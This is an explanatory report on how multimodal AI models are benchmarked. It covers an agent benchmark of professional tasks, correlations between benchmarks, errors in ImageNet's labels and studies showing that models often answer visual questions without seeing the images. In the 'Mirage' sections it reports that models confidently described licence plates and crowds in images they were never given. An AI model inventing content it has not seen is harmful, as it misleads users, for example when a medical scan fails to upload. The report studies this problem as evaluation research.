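MMMU-Pro was archived two years after its release, a shorter time than the ImageNet contest lasted after AlexNet. Saturation therefore affects any fixed test that developers try hard to pass, not just labelling tests. The case for reasoning benchmarks has to rest on what their questions contain.

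### Whole jobs: the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark

Google DeepMind moved further from the exam format in November 2026 with the Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark. It tests agents, which are models that use tools to complete a job in many steps. The agent receives a set of files and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image.

Google justifies its MKA benchmark by arguing that a model can pass most tests of office work using text alone, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*. MKA's 200 tasks depend on files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics, CT scans and elevation data. The tasks cover ten industries, with 20 for each, and each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. Specialists with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks,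 and a second specialist in the same job checked each one. Google keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Each task has a rubric of about 70 yes-or-no criteria, some worth more than others. Three quarters of the weight is for factual accuracy and a quarter for visual design. The score is a weighted share:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria counted

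Two sets of figures are in circulation because they count different criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) divides the criteria into "Regression" checks, which a capable model should pass, and harder "Climb" checks, which are meant to separate strong models. Its headline figures count only the Climb checks. Rijo gives the overall rates from Google's technical report, which are higher because they include the easier checks.

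| Model | Harder criteria only | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 73.26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54% | 71.89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 70.98% |

The top two models are 1.37 points apart overall, and Google's researchers describe the top three as "statistically indistinguishable". A rough calculation shows why. If the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 200 tasks has a standard error of 20/√200, or about 1.4 points. That is as large as the gap, so a different set of 200 tasks could easily put Gemini first. The 70 criteria per task add less precision than 70 independent criteria would, because an agent that misreads one drawing can fail a dozen related criteria at once.

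MKA is probably the best support for the claim that the newer tests cover what people use these models for. The inputs are realistic, agents can't guess from a list of options, and the top score on the harder criteria leaves plenty of room for improvement. But its scores are hard to interpret, because the agents can run code and search the web, and another model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the results. An agent can lose marks for misreading a floor plan or for making an ugly slide, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two.

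Claude Fable 5.2 is first or joint first in five of the ten industries, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads in healthcare and Claude Opus 5.5 in construction. With only 20 tasks per industry and overall scores this close, some of the changes in order are probably luck, though the models may also have different strengths.

### Do scores rise and fall together?

Even a very varied test doesn't show that a single ability explains the scores. A model could be good at maps, sheet music and X-rays because its developers trained it on each of them separately. Researchers borrow a method from human intelligence testing and check whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

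*AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme possibilities. At one extreme, every benchmark measures a separate ability and the correlations between benchmarks are zero. At the other, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. Model i's score on item j is then

y_ij = λ_j g_i + ε_ij

where g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is how strongly the item depends on it, and ε_ij is whatever is specific to that item, including luck.

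*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the visual and spatial skills a robot might need, such as judging depth, counting, and pointing to free space. Every correlation between benchmarks was positive, averaging 0.487. A single component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 55.2% of the differences between models. It correlated at 0.95 with the models' general ability, as measured by nine other benchmarks. When the researchers removed the effect of that general ability, the average correlation fell to 0.250, so about half of what the 12 benchmarks shared was general and the rest was more specific.

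A study of document tasks found a larger role for general ability. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers 45 models, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 once the analysis controlled for general ability. The usual formula for this kind of adjustment is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

where r_xy is the correlation between two tasks, and r_xg and r_yg are each task's correlation with general ability. If two tasks correlate at 0.66 with each other and at 0.8 with general ability, the adjusted correlation is (0.66 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.06. General ability then explains nearly all of the link between them. Tasks from the same family, which called on similar skills, kept an average correlation of 0.38.

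Supporters of the breadth view have trouble justifying both a large suite of benchmarks and a single average score. If the benchmarks correlate strongly, it makes sense to speak of one general ability, but a suite of 12 tests then adds little to what two or three would show. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) uses a benchmark's average rank correlation with related benchmarks to measure its redundancy. If the correlations are weak, each test adds something, but their average no longer measures any single ability.

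The mix of tests affects the ranking. Two pairs of Navasardyan and Davtyan's benchmarks were near duplicates, with correlations of 0.876 and 0.860. Merging each pair into one score moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places, including GPT-4o, which rose by nine.

### What a shared factor would show

A shared factor is useful for prediction. If scores tend to rise and fall together, a model that does better than others on MMMU-Pro will probably also do better on a similar new test. Labelling accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on other tests for PaLI's encoders, which is a point in favour of the newer tests.

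The shared ability may not be visual. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) found that some text-only benchmarks, including one of science and maths questions, ranked models in much the same order as the multimodal benchmark DynaMath, with some correlations above 0.9. A strong general factor also appears in tests without images. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a first component explained 90% of the variation for 19 models on five text benchmarks. The general factor in multimodal scores may be largely the same as the one in text scores.

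A shared factor also doesn't have to be a single mechanism inside the model. Newer models tend to have more training data, more computing power and better training methods, all of which can improve many separate skills at once. Similarly, new phones have better cameras and faster processors than old ones, though the camera and the processor are separate parts. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), an earlier analysis of how performance transferred between tasks, found six factors instead of one. Its method was different enough that this result doesn't contradict the newer studies, but it suggests that skills which improve together across models can still be separable.

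Correlations also describe how models rank, not how good any of them are. *MME-CC* (2025) tested 16 models on puzzles that depend on the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the top four in all three categories, which suggested general strength. But it scored 74.6% on visual knowledge, 29.6% on geometric puzzles and only 23.8% on spatial ones, where people scored about 96% on a sample. Newer models may do much better, but a model can rank near the top on every test and still do badly on some of them.

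Some visual tests don't fit the pattern of positive correlations. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gave models tests based on those psychologists use to measure people's visual abilities. Overall scores barely correlated with a text-reading benchmark (0.02) and correlated negatively with MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images (−0.49). One of the 20 subtests did correlate with MMMU-Pro at 0.91, but 20 subtests and 13 benchmarks give 260 correlations, so a few very high ones could be due to chance.

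None of Navasardyan and Davtyan's 12 benchmarks involves naming an object from a fixed list, so their results can't show whether labelling depends on the same general factor. The PaLI results give some reason to doubt that it does, since using a much larger language model improved captioning and question answering but hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

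## The view that labelling still measures something the newer tests miss

Defenders of ImageNet-style tests see it as an advantage that a bigger language model hardly raises scores. An ImageNet item is a photograph with no question text that could give the answer away. The validation set has 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 classes, so a model that answered "coffee mug" every time without seeing the photographs would get 0.1% right, and no other way of guessing would do better on average.

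On a four-option test such as AI2D, a model that isn't shown the image scores 25% by picking at random, and more if the question or the options contain clues. A model that knows about 46% of the answers can reach 60% by guessing the rest, whereas guessing adds almost nothing on ImageNet.

Some other long-standing vision tests, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, share this advantage. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Zamir (2025) converted several of them into text prompts and found that multimodal models were "respectable generalists".

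A model must therefore use the image to score highly on ImageNet, though not necessarily the object in it, and the score is only as reliable as the labels.

### Multimodal models as classifiers in 2024

By 2024 multimodal models could answer maths questions about tables and turn design sketches into web pages, but they were poor at naming objects. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested ten of them on four labelling benchmarks in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* GPT-4 did best on ImageNet, scoring 60.6% when the prompt listed the class names, while EVA-G, a contrastive encoder, scored 79.2%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5, which answered without a list because 1,000 names didn't fit in its prompt, scored 22.8%, compared with 74.8% for its own CLIP encoder.

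Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which LLaVA lost the information. Rewording the prompt changed its ImageNet score by about three points at most. Scoring every class name by its probability, as PaLI's developers had done, raised accuracy to 35.3%. A correction for names that are likely without any picture brought it to 47.6%. The corrected score for a name is

t × p(name | image, prompt) + (1 − t) × p(name | prompt)

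When t is greater than 1, the second term is negative, so a name scores lower for being likely on the text alone. Even with this adjustment, LLaVA was 27 points behind its encoder.

Most of the missing information was still inside the model. A linear probe on the vectors from LLaVA's last layer picked the right class for 77.1% of photographs. After the researchers trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model on ImageNet examples, LLaVA labelled 85.7% correctly, about the same as the CLIP encoder after similar training (85.2%).

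LLaVA lacked training in connecting objects with their names. It scored 82.7% on classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times in its multimodal training data, and 3.0% on those whose names appeared fewer than ten times. The encoder's own accuracy showed no such pattern. Captions could also provide this training. On a benchmark of 102 kinds of flower, LLaVA reached 97.6% after training on labels and 92.0% after training on captions that mentioned the flower's name. A low labelling score in 2024 was therefore rather weak evidence that a model's vision was poor.

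Labelling could still matter for answering questions. A model asked whether a mushroom is poisonous has to know which mushroom it is, and Zhang and colleagues argued that questions in benchmarks such as VQAv2 and MMMU rarely require more than the general category. They built ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 four-option questions about ImageNet objects. One shows a guinea pig and asks where "this object" is native to. They kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer when told the object's name and couldn't guess without it.

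GPT-4 scored 61.2% when given the picture instead of the name. If it answered correctly whenever it recognised the object and otherwise guessed with a 25% chance of being right, it must have recognised (61.2 − 25)/75, or about 48%, of the objects. This is close to its 48.5% accuracy at naming ImageNet objects without a list. The match is partly luck, since a vague idea of the object can also help to rule out options, but it would be expected if recognition limited the score.

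Training LLaVA on ImageNet's labels together with its original data raised its ImageWikiQA score by 11.8 points to 49.8%. The test favours labelling because its questions concern ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training on the labels alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its ability to answer questions. Better labelling didn't help in Brown and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because few of the questions there depended on exact names.

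### Errors in ImageNet's labels

All these comparisons treat ImageNet's labels as correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 images, but *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) cites a later estimate that around 20% of the validation labels have some kind of problem. In the "polecat" class, only 32% of the labels are correct. The contrastive encoder SigLIP 2 scored 84% on that class with a prompt describing an origami polecat, although none of the photographs shows origami. Its next best prompt scored 52%.

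In March 2026 the same group at the Czech Technical University in Prague published *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues), with new labels for 31,250 validation photographs from 625 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Trained annotators labelled every object that belonged to any ImageNet class, with a model's top 20 suggestions on screen. The team left out most wildlife classes, which non-experts can't label reliably, but kept the dog breeds.

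Only 57.8% of the photographs had exactly one valid label. Several labels were valid for 37.9%, and 4.3% had none because they showed nothing on ImageNet's list. The original label was wrong for 2,972 of the photographs that had at least one valid label. Including the photographs with no valid label, about 14% had a wrong original label.

Some ImageNet classes contained images that didn't match the meaning of the class name. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class contains pictures of sunglasses, which also have their own class. The researchers treated such pairs as interchangeable.

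### Four ways to mark the same answer

A researcher has to decide how to match a multimodal model's text to one of ImageNet's classes. For example, a model might describe a kitchen photograph labelled "coffee mug" as "white ceramic mug".

In closed-world scoring, the prompt lists all 1,000 names with an instruction to choose one. A program converts the answer and the label to lower case and compares them. An answer of "white ceramic mug" scores zero because it is not on the list.

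Kisel and colleagues also tried a repaired version, which they call CW+. The prompt is the same, but a text encoder turns any answer that isn't on the list into a vector and compares it with the vectors for the class names. The program then takes the closest name:

answer = the class k with the highest cos(e(output), e(name_k))

Here e is the text encoder, and the cosine is higher when two vectors are closer in direction. "White ceramic mug" would probably be matched to "coffee mug" and count as correct.

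Open-world scoring uses the same conversion but gives the model no list. The prompt asks for a specific name for the main object, which is closer to how people use these models.

In multiple choice, the model picks from four class names, one of them correct. The wrong names can be random or ones that a good classifier often confuses with the right one.

The table gives scores on the original labels. The multiple-choice columns use a sample of 625 photographs, one per class, and the other columns use all 31,250.

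| Model | Closed-world | CW+ | Open-world | Four options, random | Four options, confusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 99.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 99.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 99.6% | 90.7% |

LLaVA-OneVision, a later model than LLaVA-1.5, scores 43.4%, 52.7% or 62.0% on the same photographs with the same labels, depending on how the test is run. In closed-world scoring it loses many points for not following the instruction, because 26.8% of its answers were not on the list. The conversion turned 44% of those into a correct class. Only 5.3% of GPT-4o's answers were not on the list, so it gained little from the conversion, and it did worse without a list. InternVL3.5 scores 21 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision in closed-world scoring but three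 points lower in open-world scoring.

The multiple-choice columns support the case for labelling more directly. With random wrong options, LLaVA-OneVision and GPT-4o are 0.3 points apart. In the closed-world test, where the prompt listed all 1,000 names, they scored 42.6% and 74.7% on the same 625 photographs. Using four easy options removed nearly all of that gap. Confusable options restore some of it, but both models still score well above their closed-world results.

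Labelling tests can also leak answers through the way photographs are grouped. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten photographs at a time. Its accuracy was 86.0% when all ten came from the same class and 75.8% when the classes were mixed. The model tended to repeat one label for the whole batch, so the researchers used mixed batches in their main tests.

### The gap on the new labels

For the main comparison, Kisel and colleagues used whichever of open-world and CW+ scoring suited each multimodal model best. They also changed the marking so that any valid label counts as correct, and a photograph with no valid label counts as correct for every model.

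| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | One new label that contradicts the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal | 62.0% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Contrastive encoder | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
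| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

GPT-4o rises from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 stays at about 90%, so the gap between them falls from 13.7 points to 7.7. The free points for photographs without a valid label hardly affect this result, since the gap on the new labels is 8.0 points without those photographs.

Bad labels and bad scoring explain much of the reported weakness of multimodal models, as Kisel and colleagues conclude, but not all of it. On the 16,177 photographs where old and new labels agree on a single object, GPT-4o scores 86.1% and EVA-02 96.4%. That selection favours EVA-02 somewhat, because it keeps only photographs whose original labels the new labels confirmed. Still, these are the least disputed photographs in the set, and GPT-4o gets nearly four times as many of them wrong as EVA-02 does.

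### What classifiers learned from the old labels

The last column of the table covers 1,894 photographs for which the annotators chose a single label that differed from ImageNet's. The order reverses on these photographs, where GPT-4o scores 38.3% and EVA-02 scores 26.8%.

A model that misses the new label may have given the old one or something else entirely. Kisel and colleagues report how many photographs each model gets right under both sets of labels, so the two cases can be separated. EVA-02 is right on 90.13% of photographs under the original labels, but on only 84.37% under both sets. On the 5.76% that make up the difference, about 1,800 photographs, it gave an original label that the annotators had rejected. The annotators replaced the original label on 2,972 photographs, so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on roughly 61% of them. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 38%.

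When a classifier's answer matches a wrong label, the classifier probably learned the error in training. EVA-02 had learned from ImageNet's training photographs, which were labelled in much the same way as the validation set. A classifier trained on them can learn which name ImageNet tends to give a certain kind of picture, whether or not the name is correct. For example, almost all the photographs in the "black-footed ferret" class show domestic ferrets, so a classifier that learns to call domestic ferrets black-footed ferrets scores higher on the original validation set. GPT-4o learned its names mostly from other sources, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

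An expert's relabelling of 159 photographs of the weasel family supports the same conclusion. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%, which put GPT-4o ahead by six photographs.

The new labels are least reliable on the photographs where they contradict the old ones. The annotators rechecked cases where GPT-4o disagreed with them, and this time they saw the old label, their own label and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another label, about half the time. In about half of the single-label cases, they decided that their first label had been completely wrong. The recheck may have favoured GPT-4o, since the annotators saw its answers but not EVA-02's. The scores of 38.3% and 26.8% are therefore rough, although the finding that trained classifiers repeat ImageNet's errors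 more often seems sound.

### GPT-5.4 and the full validation set

The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because technical problems made GPT-5 difficult to test. Five months later, the group published results for a newer model and all 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the 50,000 original labels were wrong, 33.3% of photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% had no valid label.

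GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the new ones, while EVA-02 stayed at about 91%, so the gap between them fell from 18.8 to 13.7 points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o were tested differently, so GPT-5.4's lower scores don't necessarily mean it is worse at labelling. GPT-5.4's test used the full set, which includes the difficult wildlife classes, left out photographs with no valid label, and required the model to answer without a list of classes. On the 625 classes, having the list raised GPT-4o's score by 4.8 points. If it raised GPT-5.4's score by as much, the gap with EVA-02 on the new labels would be about nine points.

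The reversal on disputed photographs appeared again. Where the annotators' single label contradicted the original, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 35.6%.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results may understate what current models can do. But they show that a strong general model from early 2026 still named objects less accurately than a classifier built for that task.

### What remains for the best classifiers to get wrong

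The best classifiers have little room left to improve on ImageNet. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set and collected the 1,892 photographs that all of them misclassified. According to the new labels, 61% of these photographs were originally mislabelled.

Guo relates this share to the overall error rate with the formula

θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the photographs that all the classifiers fail, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of photographs that all the classifiers fail, and c is the share of wrongly labelled photographs that end up in that group. With θ at 61%, π at 11.1% and f at 3.8%, c comes to about 21%. So roughly one wrongly labelled photograph in five defeats all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than one in 50 of those with correct labels.

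Only 204 of the 1,892 photographs had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and were still misclassified by every classifier. These 204, out of a set of 50,000, are the photographs one would ordinarily call hard.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep labelling useful by making it harder. A common method is to collect the images that current models get wrong, but this also collects images with wrong labels. Of the photographs that ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, took from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. The figure is about 10% for ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the images were collected, and that is no worse than ImageNet itself. Visual question answering has a similar problem, since human annotators were much more likely to disagree on the VQAv2 questions that multimodal models fail.

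### Right answers that aren't the label

When a model isn't given a list of labels to choose from, it can give a correct answer that doesn't match the dataset's label. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" for ten labelling datasets and scored the answers in four ways.

The simplest check is whether the answer contains the label. It rejects "sofa" when the label is "couch" and accepts "trash can" when the label is "can". A second method uses a small language model to judge whether the answer fits. The other two use a text encoder to measure how close in meaning the label is to the answer. One compares the label with the whole answer, and the other compares it with the closest part of the answer.

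On datasets of car and aircraft models, one version of LLaVA-OneVision never gave the label in its answers, but the judge accepted 76.7% of them. The model had apparently given broad answers such as "car". Whether a broad answer is good enough depends on what the person asking wants to know, but ImageNet-style labelling always requires the exact name.

Conti and colleagues combined two of the measures to separate correct but generic answers, such as "dog" for a pug, from wrong but specific ones, such as "pomeranian". Telling the models to be specific made their answers worse. Tailored questions, such as "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of "What type of object", worked better and turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. The models could therefore give some exact names that they hadn't given in response to the general question.

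The researchers also examined answers that matched the label in neither wording nor meaning. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of these answers named something else in the picture, according to a separate program that lists an image's contents. The range is approximate because that program makes mistakes, but it fits the Prague annotators' finding that many photographs have several valid labels.

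### Texture, background and printed words

Even a correct label on a photograph of one object doesn't show how the model recognised it. Researchers can test this with images that give an object the wrong surface, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and typically 0.2 to 0.4 for neural networks.

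Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became sharp, to imitate how infants' eyesight develops. An ordinary network trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and labelled 63.0% of test images correctly. A network of the same design trained with their method had a shape bias of 0.70 and labelled 65.0% correctly. The accuracies are so close that comparing them alone would not reveal that the first network relied mainly on texture and the second mainly on shape.

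Models can also take the answer from the background. Lu and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of scenes whose parts are arranged to form a large, simple shape that people recognise easily. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, even though the prompt told them to look for it. Most models named the scene instead. These models are now old, but the result shows that supervised classifiers weren't the only models that answered from the background.

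Volkov and colleagues tested the effect of background by cropping photographs tightly around each labelled object. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier, fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the crops. Gemma 4, a multimodal model from Google, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put it slightly ahead. Part of the drop has other causes. Many of the crops show small objects that weren't the main subject, and EVA-02 had trained on whole photographs. The researchers also made larger crops, each with exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as would fit. With this background included, EVA-02 led again, by 77.8% to 65.8%.

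Finally, some photographs contain the answer in writing. The annotators marked 284 single-label photographs in which a person would have to read text to identify the object. Qwen3-VL scored 91.5% on these and 76.0% on single-label photographs overall. EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, did worse on the 284 than on the rest. A multimodal model that reads the name on a package has used the image, but its correct answer is evidence of reading more than of recognising objects.

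## The view that scores reflect language knowledge more than sight

Sceptics of the newer benchmarks argue that models often get the right answer without processing the image at all, even to read text such as the name on a package. On this view, a high score mostly shows how much a language model knows and how well it can guess from the wording of a question.

The sceptics' best evidence is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study that found leading models kept most of their accuracy on well-known benchmarks when the images were left out. One of the group's senior members was Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet.

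### Six benchmarks without the images

The group tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four. Three of the benchmarks were general: MMMU-Pro and two tests on videos, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. The others were VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about medical scans), MedXpertQA-MM (exam-style medical questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images).

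Each model took every test with and without the images. The prompts were the same both times, so they still told the model to answer from the image and never mentioned that it was missing. Blind accuracy is the accuracy a model reaches without the image, and the mirage score compares it with the normal result:

mirage score = blind accuracy / accuracy with the image

The models' average mirage scores were between 0.7 and 0.8. Benchmark averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, with the medical tests at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without the image exceeded the gain from adding it.

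The models often described the missing images as well. The group wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them without pictures. Every model gave a confident description more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. Miah, Haque and colleagues later found similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, in 14 models (*Detect Before You Leap*, 2026).

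A model that invents an image when none is supplied is dangerous if a medical scan fails to upload, but this is a separate problem from high blind accuracy, because the same model may still use a real image properly. Miah and colleagues cut the rate to 7.5% by using a CLIP encoder to check whether an image fits the question, which leaves the model's own vision unchanged.

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

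ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the large multimodal models they compared it with. It also beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty, whom Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested on 200 cases for *ReXVQA*. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. The text-only model, unlike the residents, had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. That training probably helped a great deal, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays, and questions from a single writer tend to share patterns of wording that a model can learn.

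The experiment shows that many ReXVQA answers can be predicted from the text alone. It doesn't show that general models, which usually take such tests without this training, use the same patterns. But it does undermine Pal and colleagues' claim that AI has surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays, which they based on the 83.8% that Google's medical model MedGemma scored on the residents' cases. Since a model can beat the residents without seeing any X-rays, MedGemma's lead is weak evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do.

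### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark builders often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without being told in 23 subjects, lower in five, and the same in two.

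The researchers conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes there is an image. The drop seems real, but this explanation is uncertain because they tested only one model with one wording of the instruction. They also asked the model for a reason, and being told to guess may simply make a model try less hard. Benchmark builders who rely on telling models to guess will probably miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

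### Leaked answers and prior knowledge

In *MMGist*, a larger audit from June 2026, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues examined where blind accuracy comes from. They gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers per question from each model. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D's school science diagrams and 51.2% on MMMU's college exam questions.

Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. Assuming the models guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they could work out about 56% of AI2D's answers from the text. For MMMU, where random guessing scores about 24%, they could work out about 36%.

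Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to reach these answers. The first is leakage from the wording, when the question or its options make only one answer plausible. The question "Why is one of the mugs upside down?", for example, states the fact that was hard to see. The second is prior knowledge. Anyone who remembers school science can say which process turns water into vapour without looking at the diagram of the water cycle.

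Answers can also leak through patterns across a whole benchmark. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on MM-AU, a five-option benchmark about videos of traffic accidents. The models averaged 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it. One phrasing was the correct answer 234 times, so a model could do well by choosing options that resembled it. On TrafficQA, a similar benchmark, the same models improved from 30.9% without the video to 42.7% with it.

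Models can also score points without seeing the images when one answer is correct much more often than the others. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models given no images answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another, scoring 51% on the first and 43% on the second.

A model's prior knowledge can include the test itself, because benchmarks are public and their questions and answers can end up in training data. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The names contain no information about microscopy or medicine that would help answer the questions, so the model had probably learned something about the benchmarks.

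In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model can also form a false internal image and answer from that. They looked at questions for which a model gave much the same answer with and without the image. On VQA-RAD, another model judged that a person would need the image for 98% of these questions, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the idea a hypothesis, and other explanations are possible. For example, two answers to a yes-or-no question will often match by chance.

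Asadi and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to rely on text. Training rewards a model for the right answer however it got there, and a model that already knows a lot can often answer without the picture. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by training small models on geometry problems with a blank grey image in place of every diagram. When tested with the real diagrams, the 3-billion-parameter model had improved about half as much as a model of the same size trained normally, and the 7-billion-parameter model nearly four fifths as much.

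So models can learn much of what earns the reward without seeing the diagrams. But the smaller model's gain mostly disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test too, so it was still using diagrams at test time despite having trained without them.

### Correcting for chance

*AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, The Decoder's report on the Stanford study, concluded that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30% of performance. That estimate attributes every lucky guess to the text.

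The finding that blind accuracy exceeds the gain from the image has the same weakness. If a is accuracy with the image and b is blind accuracy, the gain is a − b. Blind accuracy exceeds the gain when b > a − b, which means only that the mirage score, b/a, is above 0.5.

Blind accuracy, meaning accuracy without the images, can exceed the gain from adding them even on a test with no leaks. Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test with the images and 25%, which is pure chance, without them. All of its above-chance accuracy comes from the images, yet its blind accuracy (25%) exceeds the gain (15 points) and its mirage score is 0.63. The same happens to any model that falls to chance without the images and scores under 50% with them. On a yes-or-no test such as VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%, that threshold rises to 100%.

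Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance level, c, from both accuracies:

corrected score = (b − c) / (a − c)

For example, if a model scores 80% with the image and 56% without it on a four-option test, its mirage score is 56/80, or 0.70. The corrected score is (56 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 31/55, or 0.56. If the model guesses at random on every question it can't solve, the corrected score is the number of questions it can solve without the image divided by the number it can solve with it.

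The correction matters most when a model does badly. In tests of a small model, Ye and colleagues found mirage scores of 0.83 on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a maths benchmark with diagrams. These scores made the two tests look equally easy to answer without the images, but the corrected scores were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

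Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to apply the correction to three of their models on three benchmarks. Chance accuracy is 25% on the version of MMMU-Pro they used and 20% on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Blind | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
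| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
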